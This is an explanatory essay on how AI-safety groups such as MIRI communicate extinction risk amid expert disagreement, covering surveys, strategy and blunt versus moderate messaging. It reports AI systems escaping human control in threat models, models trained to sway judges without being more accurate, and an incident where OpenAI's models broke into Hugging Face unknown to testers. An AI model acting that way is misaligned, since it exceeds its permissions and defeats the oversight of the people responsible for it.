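# Communicating the risk of human extinction from AI when experts disagree about it

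## What is claimed, who disputes it and who does the communicating

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. A small group of organisations, mostly nonprofits in the United States and Britain, tries to convince lawmakers and the public that this risk is serious enough for governments to limit the most advanced AI. These safety advocates have to make their case while AI researchers disagree about the risk. Some expect extinction, some think it unlikely but worth great effort to prevent, and some think the subject distracts from present harms, meaning damage that AI already does or will probably do soon, such as lost jobs or harm to children.

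A few terms recur throughout the debate. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the stage before it, at which a system matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual work. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Published figures range from close to zero to above 99%, and part of that spread may come from people defining the term differently. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others count the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

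### The argument and its critics

The advocates' case runs roughly as follows.

1. Developers are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed soon.
2. Nobody knows how to make such a system reliably do what people intend.
3. A system that capable, pursuing goals nobody meant it to have, could escape human control.
4. Humanity could then die out, because the system would have the means to kill people and nobody could stop it.

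The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research and advocacy nonprofit in California, makes a stronger claim. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said technical research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent extinction.

Few people dispute that the leading companies are trying, but experts disagree about whether present methods can get them there. In an April 2026 lecture, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are not the future of AI and that human-like intelligence needs a new approach (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). In an earlier survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Opinion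 may have shifted since then. When the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 published researchers in October 2026, 22% thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years (Playtech, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*). Yet 52% still thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough, and only 6% believed that superintelligence already existed.

The alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI do what people intend, is more widely accepted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes it as an open scientific problem and gives two ways training can go wrong. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that their answers were correct, without making the answers more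 accurate. A system may also draw the wrong lesson from its examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, but when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It is unknown how far such failures carry over to much more capable systems.

Experts disagree most about whether AI could escape human control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this would require a system with the abilities to undermine control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Some experts think that AI will never acquire those abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 the report judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, partly because agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) still consistently failed at longer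 work. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, during a test and without the knowledge of the researchers running it. According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, LeCun attributed this to human error, saying that OpenAI had not isolated the agents properly and that they did what their makers had designed them to do. In September, by contrast, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano looked at the state of the field and saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

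Someone can accept all this and still doubt that AI will cause human extinction. In the usual scenarios, a rogue system designs a pathogen, cripples infrastructure through cyberattacks or manipulates people into helping it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, accepts that AI carries many real risks. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he rejects extinction by 2030 as fantasy and argues that the constant attention to it has made matters worse. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* adds an objection, which Marcus also makes, that most AI insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields, such as biology, from which they expect it to come. This is a fair objection to particular scenarios, but it is weaker against the general worry that a much more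 capable adversary would find a route its opponents had not thought of. That general worry is also very hard to test.

LeCun has a political objection too. He fears that large firms will use regulation to shut out new competitors, and that talk of extinction frightens the public without doing any good.

### What the surveys of researchers show

The best-known estimate comes from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which wrote to about 20,000 authors who had published in six leading venues and got 2,778 replies. The median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity at 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the mean was 16.2%, so a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up.

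Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought they presupposed that AI is an existential threat. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers several such criticisms. The invitation did not mention risk. Different respondents saw different versions of the extinction question, and the median for each version was 5% or 10%. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so it is unlikely that people who were already very worried about AI produced the result. These points do not make the median a reliable forecast, and AI Impacts does not present it as one.

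A larger survey from University College London seems to point the other way. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires from the summer of 2024, which asked researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing that worried them most about AI. About 3% named existential risk. The paper concludes that most researchers see AI as a "normal technology", a powerful tool whose dangers lie mainly in how people use it. The phrase comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. But the answers varied so widely that even the most common worry, malicious use, reached only 10.6%. Adding the answers about alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) to those about existential risk brings the total to at most 8.4%, since one answer could fall under several headings.

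The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. The 2023 question measured probability and the London one measured priority, and a communicator who quotes either as the verdict of the field misuses it. Each team also criticises the other's methods. AI Impacts puts the London response rate at 4%, against 15% for its own survey, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Both London figures are correct, because 7.6% of the 99,516 people invited started the questionnaire and about 4% were included in the analysis.

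Both surveys predate the events of 2026, but the newest poll, by Cybernews, does not. It found that 30% of respondents thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. Playtech reports that nearly half nonetheless expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. The poll had 103 respondents, and even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the results can suggest that concern is widespread but not that it has grown.

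In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a May and June 2026 survey of a forecasting panel, the median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Such estimates depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years, but there the term covered a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is far short of extinction.

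Advocates sometimes claim more agreement than surveys show. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, describes "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI are a significant threat. The surveys support the weaker claim that a substantial share of researchers think the chance is too high to ignore. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. Three mathematics professors answered 60–80%, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a further group refused to estimate it.

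It is unclear why experts disagree so widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned. Advocates can take this to mean that studying the arguments makes people more concerned, but people who are already worried are also more likely to study them. AI Impacts' result for respondents who had barely considered the matter fits neither explanation well.

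### The organisations

MIRI is the oldest of the groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. MIRI now wants an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Failing that, it wants governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. Its communications staff follow unusually strict rules on candour.

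Two younger groups ask for similarly large changes. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that Andrea Miotti founded and runs, asks governments to ban the development of superintelligence. It briefs legislators and sponsors videos by popular YouTube creators. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises protests and wants a worldwide pause on training the most powerful AI systems until developers can show that those systems are safe.

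The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, awards grants and organises open letters. In March 2023 it called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In October 2025 it called for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. It also started a programme in 2025 that has funded 30 media projects by online creators and others. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, is best known for the extinction statement of 2023.

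The remaining two focus on public opinion. The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank, commissions polls of US voters and uses the results to argue for regulation. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans, studies what people think about AI and how to reach them. Its research found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. This is a problem of salience, meaning how important people think an issue is compared with others, which is separate from whether they agree with the advocates when asked.

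### From elites to a mass audience

For about a decade the movement hardly addressed the public. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, rich donors from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade influential institutions that the danger was real, and people from the programmes they funded took jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. MIRI also spoke mostly to technical audiences who might do the research.

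The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023 changed the audience for these warnings. Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium in *TIME* that March, and the article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton (who shared the Turing Award with him and LeCun) and hundreds of other scientists and public figures. The Center wanted to make the most severe risks easier to discuss openly and to show how many experts took them seriously. Brevity helped, because the statement gives no probability, date, account of how extinction would happen or policy, and people who disagreed about all four could sign it. The signatures are good evidence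 that leading figures in the field were concerned, but they don't show that the signatories agreed on what to do.

The statement also encouraged MIRI. Later in 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the US Senate, opened a forum on AI by asking attendees for their p(doom). MIRI would not have predicted this, and non-specialists had also reacted more sensibly to the argument than it expected. In its 2024 update MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. One staff member disagreed in a footnote, arguing that stronger technical arguments aimed at scientific advisers, regulators and company decision-makers would do more than philosophical ones aimed at the public.

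Mass campaigns followed in 2025 and 2026. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute began paying online creators to cover the subject. According to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek, the "doomers" seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before the summer of 2026, while attention went to AI's economic promise and economic dangers. The Hugging Face break-in in July and the September resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said the companies were gambling with people's lives, then brought the subject into the mainstream news.

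### Why the message is hard to deliver

The argument for extinction risk is hard to communicate partly because it rests on ideas that most listeners don't understand. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, warned a room of video creators that nobody outside the field talks about "recursive self-improvement", AI building better versions of itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he has more success telling strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die." That opening gets attention, but it puts an upsetting conclusion before the reasoning that might support it, and there is no precedent to offer listeners who ask for one.

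Some of the warnings come from people at the companies building the technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in September 2026 that a real loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Such remarks lend the advocates authority, since these people know the systems and have money to lose from restrictions. They also invite the reply that the industry is advertising its own power. Talking Points Memo observed that reaction among left-leaning critics within days of Coxon's resignation.

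Campaigners against nuclear weapons and climate change faced only some of these problems. After August 1945 nobody needed persuading that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. Climate campaigners can point to measured warming and to the overwhelming scientific consensus, set out in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's assessments, that humans are causing it. The nearest equivalent for AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes loss of control as a risk whose likelihood, nature and timing are all unusually ambiguous. Oil companies spent years casting doubt on climate science, whereas the heads of the leading AI companies signed the extinction statement and continued to develop the technology. Bengio has also said that climate change left decades in which to respond and that AI may not, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence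 Could Kill Humans*.

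## Deciding how blunt to be

An organisation whose staff believe that AI may kill everyone can use a blunt message, which opens with that belief and asks for proportionate measures, such as a worldwide halt. A moderate message opens with milder claims and smaller requests that more people already accept, such as safety tests before release. Some people who expect catastrophe use the moderate message, so the dispute is partly about AI and partly about how listeners react.

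### MIRI's 2024 strategy

MIRI explained its choice in a May 2024 communications strategy by Gretta Duleba, who then managed its communications team. It aimed to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems worldwide, though MIRI does want humanity to build smarter-than-human AI once people know how to do so safely. Duleba worried that ordinary political bargaining would weaken any law into an ineffective compromise. She thought lawmakers would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, including their own children. In the meantime, MIRI asked governments and companies to prepare the means to shut development down.

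MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff. Some cannot judge technical claims, so MIRI also wanted to reach the advisers they rely on, especially people with national security experience who think carefully about risk. It did not expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts and did not think it had to. It also addressed the public, because elected politicians want to please their constituents. It kept talking to technical readers partly because only they could hold its arguments to a high standard.

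Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic. They told her to stay within the Overton window, the range of ideas considered respectable in politics, and to build up credibility instead of losing it by sounding strange. She gave three reasons for refusing.

1. Many organisations already take the pragmatic approach. Many of their staff agree with MIRI in private and say something weaker in public, so hardly anyone fills the candid end of the range.
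2. Audiences are numb to ordinary politics and know when someone is manipulating them.
3. The measures MIRI wants are so large that only the full argument will move anyone to adopt them. Duleba called this probably the most important reason.

The last reason depends on MIRI's view of the danger. If only a halt can prevent extinction, persuading people to adopt smaller measures achieves very little, so bluntness is worth trying even if it is unlikely to work. Someone who thinks that testing rules and better security would noticeably reduce the risk has more to lose by alienating the people who could adopt them. Duleba accepted that MIRI might be ignored or lose invitations in the short term, but she expected its reputation for straight talk to survive.

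MIRI planned both "rock" content, such as books and websites, which stays useful for years, and "wave" content, such as interviews and social media posts, which follows the news. Someone might hear a MIRI spokesperson on a talk show, look up the website, read the book and then follow MIRI online for regular reminders. The team saw work to do on almost every part of this cycle, but decided to start with rock content because the rest built on it and investment there would achieve the most.

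It also decided to leave some work to others. It would not organise protests, which did not suit its strengths, or build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because it thought that by the time anyone could demonstrate the worst ones, it would be too late. It also would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, since his time and energy were already a bottleneck.

### The rules of hard mode

Mitchell Howe taught high school English for 19 years before joining MIRI as a writer in 2024. That December, he described the team's rules in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*.

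1. Writers do not mince words. They avoid euphemisms and academic phrasing, and try to sound exactly as alarmed as they think the situation warrants. This makes it hard to mistake an extinction warning for a complaint about faulty software. Howe accepts that it sometimes costs respectability.
2. They say only what they believe is true. They may not repeat hearsay or invent explanations for things they do not understand, and they have to label guesses as guesses. Their claims should then survive checking. But audiences often want a vivid account of how AI would kill people, and a writer who keeps to this rule has to present any such story as conjecture.
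3. They do not knowingly use weak arguments, even for a conclusion they are sure of. A critic who demolishes one bad argument can discredit the good ones beside it. The price is slow editing and the loss of some lines that would have worked.
4. They do not haggle. MIRI asks for a halt that might last decades because it thinks nothing less will do, and not as an opening bid or a stepping stone to something else. Lawmakers can take the request at face value, but MIRI has little to offer in a negotiation. The off switch fits the rule only if MIRI thinks it worth having for its own sake.
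5. They do not play "4-D chess", Howe's name for plans that hide their purpose or depend on reactions to reactions. This would exclude backing a child-safety bill in the hope that the agency it created would one day restrict superintelligence. MIRI then has no secret plan for opponents to expose, but it gives up indirect routes that other campaigners use.
6. They do not chase applause. Howe thinks that crowd-pleasing language interferes with critical thinking, and he measures progress by useful action instead of approval. The team probably loses some reach, since people like to share what pleases them.
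7. They leave party politics out, including phrases that might remind readers of it. This keeps politicians of every party within reach, though MIRI has to do without the energy that partisans bring to a cause.

Howe found that readers may not notice when writers follow the rules. Most people are used to writing that tries to sell them something, and they have learned to discount it. He fears that when MIRI's writers make a piece friendly and engaging, readers will treat it as marketing, assume the claims are exaggerated and look for a hidden motive. They may then mistake a warning meant literally for an appeal for donations. Dense technical prose carries less of this risk, but it loses the wider audience MIRI was trying to reach.

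His own answer is to think of the job as barely persuasion. MIRI shows people the facts as it understands them and expects its conclusion to seem as logical to them as it does to its staff. This view may help a writer stay honest, but it is unlikely to reassure a suspicious reader, because MIRI's stated objective is to convince governments to shut down part of an industry. One commenter on the post suggested telling readers openly that MIRI is trying to inform them rather than persuade them. Anyone can claim that, so a better test might be whether MIRI concedes points that hurt its case and asks for the same thing in private as in public.

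In the same discussion, Howe said MIRI was still debating how much human warmth to use. He suspected MIRI would need some to get people to act, but he wanted to keep it out of the account of the facts.

### What the rules cost, and what MIRI changed

MIRI published little in the first year of its new strategy. Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* lists many false starts in trying to write both approachably and precisely, and says the new website missed its planned launch dates. Some of the team were disappointed by how little they had written for the public.

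Staff also disagreed about how audiences think. Senior staff knew the many ways clever, technical readers misunderstand MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had taught difficult ideas to ordinary audiences. Each group doubted that the other's approach would work, and by spring 2024 Duleba had concluded this was a major obstacle to finishing anything. The team tried some quick message tests, and she held long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about AI, but many questions remained unanswered.

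Spokespeople were scarce as well. In 2023 the media wanted more interviews than MIRI could give, particularly with Yudkowsky. Demand had fallen somewhat by 2024, but the role remained very hard to fill.

Howe blamed the writing more than anything else for the delays, and MIRI's standards made the writing hard. Hiring three people onto a team of two, trouble with web developers and a change of plans midway through the year also contributed. For 2025 the team planned to publish on time even when it was not fully satisfied with the wording.

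MIRI's team spent most of 2025 on one major piece of content, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to MIRI's hiring notice for 2026, the team let other things slide while it prepared the launch. MIRI reported that reviews were often polarised and that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, but it did not yet know how much of this would lead to action.

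For 2026, MIRI planned to make less new material and help other people use what it already had. It also wanted to respond faster to news and try many formats at once. In its hiring notice, it sought two to eight people, including someone to build contacts with journalists and video creators and an analyst to find out which messages worked. By March the communications team had grown from five people to thirteen, according to a summary of *MIRI Newsletter 125*. Donations helped it grow. A December 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million, but MIRI then received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor.

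MIRI has also moved a little towards the moderates' methods. In June 2026 it announced AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service that covers jobs, privacy and robots as well as extinction. MIRI hopes that readers who come for those subjects will become more willing to consider its views on the long-term danger. This resembles the moderate practice of starting with what people already care about. Because MIRI announced this purpose, the approach does not break the rule against hidden intentions, but it does rely on one reaction leading to another. In an April 2026 summary of its governance research, MIRI also recommends the off switch partly because it would reduce the risks of terrorism and geopolitical instability, which worry people who do not expect extinction.

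The main request has not softened. In November 2025, MIRI's researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that would halt dangerous advances in AI and preserve access to current, safe applications.

### The case for moderation

In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes himself as a moderate. He spends most of his time on safety measures that AI companies could adopt on a small budget, and on ways to get them to increase that budget slightly. He says he does not necessarily disagree with the radicals. His approach makes most sense if a halt to AI development is unlikely, since each measure can reduce the risk even if nobody accepts the whole argument for extinction risk. It also needs people inside the companies to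 keep listening.

A senator worried about biological weapons, a company that already tests its models and an advocate who expects extinction can all vote or lobby for a law making such tests compulsory, without endorsing one another's reasons. If an adviser's first proposal turns out to be practical, officials may ask for another. The adviser can raise more alarming possibilities, such as extinction, once officials have some reason to trust the adviser's judgement, which they lack at the start. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this behind-the-scenes work the "inside game" and notes that it has historically been the movement's main approach.

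Partial laws may be worth having too. In mid-2024, after California's SB 1047 had passed the state senate, MIRI described it as requiring developers to test models before deployment and monitor them afterwards if training had taken at least 10^26 computing operations and cost $100 million. Shlegeris thinks the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have reduced the risk of AI taking control, though it fell far short of everything he would want.

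The veto also points to a weakness in the moderate record. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht opposes attempts to create a popular movement, but acknowledges that the idea was gaining ground in the weeks before MIRI's book appeared because AI safety advocates had few recent policy wins and saw no obvious path to more. Moderates give up candour in exchange for results, so their approach is harder to defend when the results do not come.

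### Soares's case for courage

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, attacked the moderate approach in June 2025 in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He argued that many advocates, especially in Washington, talk about dangers they think will sound respectable and leave out the one that motivates them. At a dinner in late 2024, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that self-improving AI could wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

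Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the real problem plainly, and he thinks people can do this politely. A speaker can tell a senator that he need not agree, offer to explain the reasons, and suggest working together where their interests overlap. The test is whether the words match the speaker's beliefs. A biosecurity specialist who warns that terrorists could use AI to make a pathogen may be candid, but Soares objects when someone who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger raises bioweapons because they are easier to discuss. He argues that this confuses listeners, wastes meetings, makes people suspicious, and uses up credibility the speaker will need next year.

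Soares's evidence is mostly the reception of the book before publication. He recalls approaching seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But few of the celebrities he wrote to without an introduction replied, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. The responses from the seven professionals show that serious people outside the field will engage with a blunt argument, which many moderates doubted, but not that they will back a halt, since endorsing a book is a much smaller commitment than supporting a bill. Soares noted that none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private had yet been willing to do so publicly.

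The argument about SB 1047 shows how differently the two sides read the same events. Soares had advised its drafters to focus explicitly on extinction. One of them, a friend of his, concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have passed in a weaker form. Soares noticed instead that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance spoke of AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry or a gift to its biggest firms. He thought this was understandable, because nobody who believed that everyone was about to die would ask for annual safety reports. (That description leaves out the testing and monitoring in the mid-2024 version, though the legislature did weaken the bill.)

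In the replies, Shlegeris said that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched sides to support it. The companies and investors lobbying against it certainly would not have. Soares said he had no strong view on whether his version would have been more likely to pass. As far as he could remember, he had expected it to do worse in the legislature and better in public debate. He also admitted that the episode fitted both his theory and his friend's, so it did not show which was right.

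Shlegeris and Soares also disagreed about why Washington had become more receptive. Shlegeris gave almost all the credit to improvements in AI. Soares agreed that these mattered but said congressional staff had already been receptive in the summer of 2023, and credited people who had spent years making the case bluntly. Later events have not settled the question. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Few companies would have said this in 2023, but the models were also far more capable by 2026.

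Shlegeris made a more practical objection too. A speaker who treats a claim as obvious when the listener has never considered it may seem to think the listener is stupid. He prefers to state his concerns plainly and admit which ones are harder to accept. For example, it is fairly easy to believe that AI will be enormously important, but much harder to believe that it might want to take what belongs to us. Soares largely agreed, and said he did not want anyone to pretend. They still disagree mainly about what to put in the bill, and less about how to talk to the senator.

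### What moderates believe in private

Duleba's claim that many moderates privately agree with MIRI matters because it implies that they are hiding something. Some evidence supports it. Soares says that the other guests at his dinner were surprised that candour worked, and that they have since spoken more openly. Someone who replied to his essay suggested that many people in the field wish AI development would stop but tell outsiders that stopping is naive. Another participant admitted to sometimes making that mistake. In 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that about 1,337 employees of AI companies had publicly asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. Some of them may have held that view for years, but others may have changed their minds as AI advanced.

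Other evidence suggests that much of the disagreement is real. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews with people in the field, lists "advocating for an unhelpful pause" among the mistakes interviewees thought the movement had made. The interviewer chose the sample partly for diversity of opinion, and nobody from MIRI was available, so the series cannot show how common this view is. Still, one would not expect this criticism if moderates merely lacked nerve. One critic of Soares compared calls to stop AI with Iranian leftists' demands for an end to the Shah's rule. The leftists had good reason to want it to end, but much depended on what replaced it.

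Connor Leahy and a co-author named Gabe urged everyone who wants to stop progress towards AGI to say so publicly. They doubted private assurances because people who claim to agree sometimes reveal, when asked to speak publicly, that they want to keep racing.

MIRI's claim therefore seems partly right. Many moderates appear to think the race is reckless but say so less often than they could. Fewer seem to think governments should impose a halt now, and those who reject that policy are not cowardly for not calling for it. They could still follow some of Soares's advice by saying openly that the race is reckless and then explaining why a halt might make matters worse.

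### Whether blunt groups help moderate ones

A blunt group might help moderate ones by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by making the whole cause look absurd. Researchers who study social movements call this the radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested it in two online experiments with a total of 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants first read about a campaign group whose aims and tactics varied, then about a moderate group whose description stayed the same. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within one year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles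 at employees' cars.

Radical tactics made the moderate group slightly more popular. In the climate experiment, average support for the moderate group was 73.2 after participants read about the violence and 69.3 after they read about the marches, a difference of about a seventh of a standard deviation. A radical aim had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment, but it greatly reduced support for the group that held it. In the animal rights experiment, average support for that group was 4.46 with a moderate aim and 2.53 with a radical one, a bigger difference than its tactics made.

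MIRI combines a radical aim with conventional tactics such as books, interviews and briefings. If these results carry over, bluntness reduces support for MIRI and neither helps nor harms moderate groups much. But they may not. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which probably strengthened the contrast between them, and no opponent tried to convince them that the groups were really the same. The participants were also members of the public judging organisations, whereas MIRI mainly wants to influence policymakers.

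A British survey found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, questioned 1,415 people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week trying to block the M25 motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation. Awareness was not randomly assigned, so a growing interest in the climate could explain both changes. The survey also found some signs of polarisation. Like the experiments, it found benefits from disruptive tactics, which MIRI does not use.

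Such tactics can backfire for the AI movement too. Transformer reported that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, which campaigns against superintelligence. PauseAI, a separate organisation, issued a statement condemning violence, presumably because it expected outsiders to confuse the two groups.

Blunt and moderate groups may also hurt each other by disagreeing in public. *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* argues that if MIRI says alignment is nearly hopeless and other experts say it is achievable, their efforts will tend to cancel out and outsiders will have an excuse to ignore both. None of the research above tested this, because the groups that participants read about never criticised each other. The risk seems greater for AI than for climate change, since lawmakers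 have no comparable scientific consensus on AI to fall back on.

### One briefing, two openings

Suppose that an organisation that shares MIRI's beliefs is briefing a legislator's adviser in late 2026. Its staff could begin bluntly, in the manner of MIRI's *The Problem*, which tells general readers near the start that the expected outcome is extinction:

> Several companies are trying to build AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. We believe that if anyone succeeds with today's methods, the likely result is human extinction. Many experts think the danger is smaller than we do, but hundreds of scientists and public figures, along with the heads of the leading companies, have said reducing it should be a global priority. We want your government to seek an international agreement to halt development of more powerful systems.

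They could also begin moderately:

> In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems without the researchers' knowledge. Developers are working on more capable models, and scientists disagree about how well the safeguards will hold. We want the law to require companies to have their most powerful models independently tested before release, and to report incidents like this one to the government promptly.

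After the blunt opening, the adviser knows what the organisation fears, what it wants and why the request is so large. If the adviser is already worried, like the official at Soares's dinner, the conversation can go straight to what a halt would involve. Otherwise, the conversation will probably turn into an argument about whether extinction is plausible, and may end there. Even a sympathetic adviser may hesitate to pass the message on, because a colleague will ask whether the adviser believes it.

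With the moderate opening, the organisation starts from an event the adviser can look up and asks for something a legislator could put in a bill. Other groups can support that request for their own reasons. But the adviser may leave thinking the problem is poor testing and a testing law would solve it. If the organisation comes back a year later to ask for a worldwide halt, it will have to explain why it did not mention a halt before. An opponent who finds the organisation's real views on its website can raise the question sooner.

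Every sentence in the moderate opening is true, and an organisation that thinks testing is the best available policy could use it without hiding anything. If an organisation that shares MIRI's beliefs used it, though, it would be leaving out its main point. It could include that point and keep most of the opening's advantages by adding, "We should tell you that we expect much worse than this and would prefer a halt, but we think these measures are worth having anyway." *Adversarialness, honesty, attribution; re: how to talk in DC* similarly advises listening to officials and discussing the concerns they already have, while still sharing one's own view. Some advisers will lose interest at the word "halt", but those who keep listening will know what the organisation believes.

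## Deciding how certain to sound

An organisation can be blunt about extinction and still say that it is unsure. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. MIRI is just as blunt but close to certain. Organisations therefore have to decide how certain to sound separately from how blunt to be. This is awkward for extinction because there are no past cases to count and experts' estimates run from almost 0% to almost 100%.

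### Your own view or the range of views

One hard mode rule requires MIRI's writers to express their uncertainty. In the comments under *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, a reader named Seth and a MIRI employee disagreed about what to do when MIRI's leaders have very little uncertainty to express. The employee stressed that these were personal views.

Seth shared the worry about AI but thought that overstated certainty was damaging the whole movement's credibility. He argued that confidence above 99% in something so theoretical sounds crazy and lets critics mock the "doomers" either for overrating their knowledge or for exaggerating on purpose. He preferred to say that some experts think disaster is 99% likely and others 1%, so humanity collectively does not know. He expected that to alarm people enough. It would also help with outsiders who see MIRI's position as the opinion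 of one man, Yudkowsky.

The MIRI employee replied that MIRI is one of many voices decision-makers hear, and that it labels its views as its own rather than the field's. The employee wrote that saying "we're really not sure" is a bad strategy "if you really are sure", meaning that it is dishonest. A group that promised to argue only from the consensus might also end up arguing against its own beliefs.

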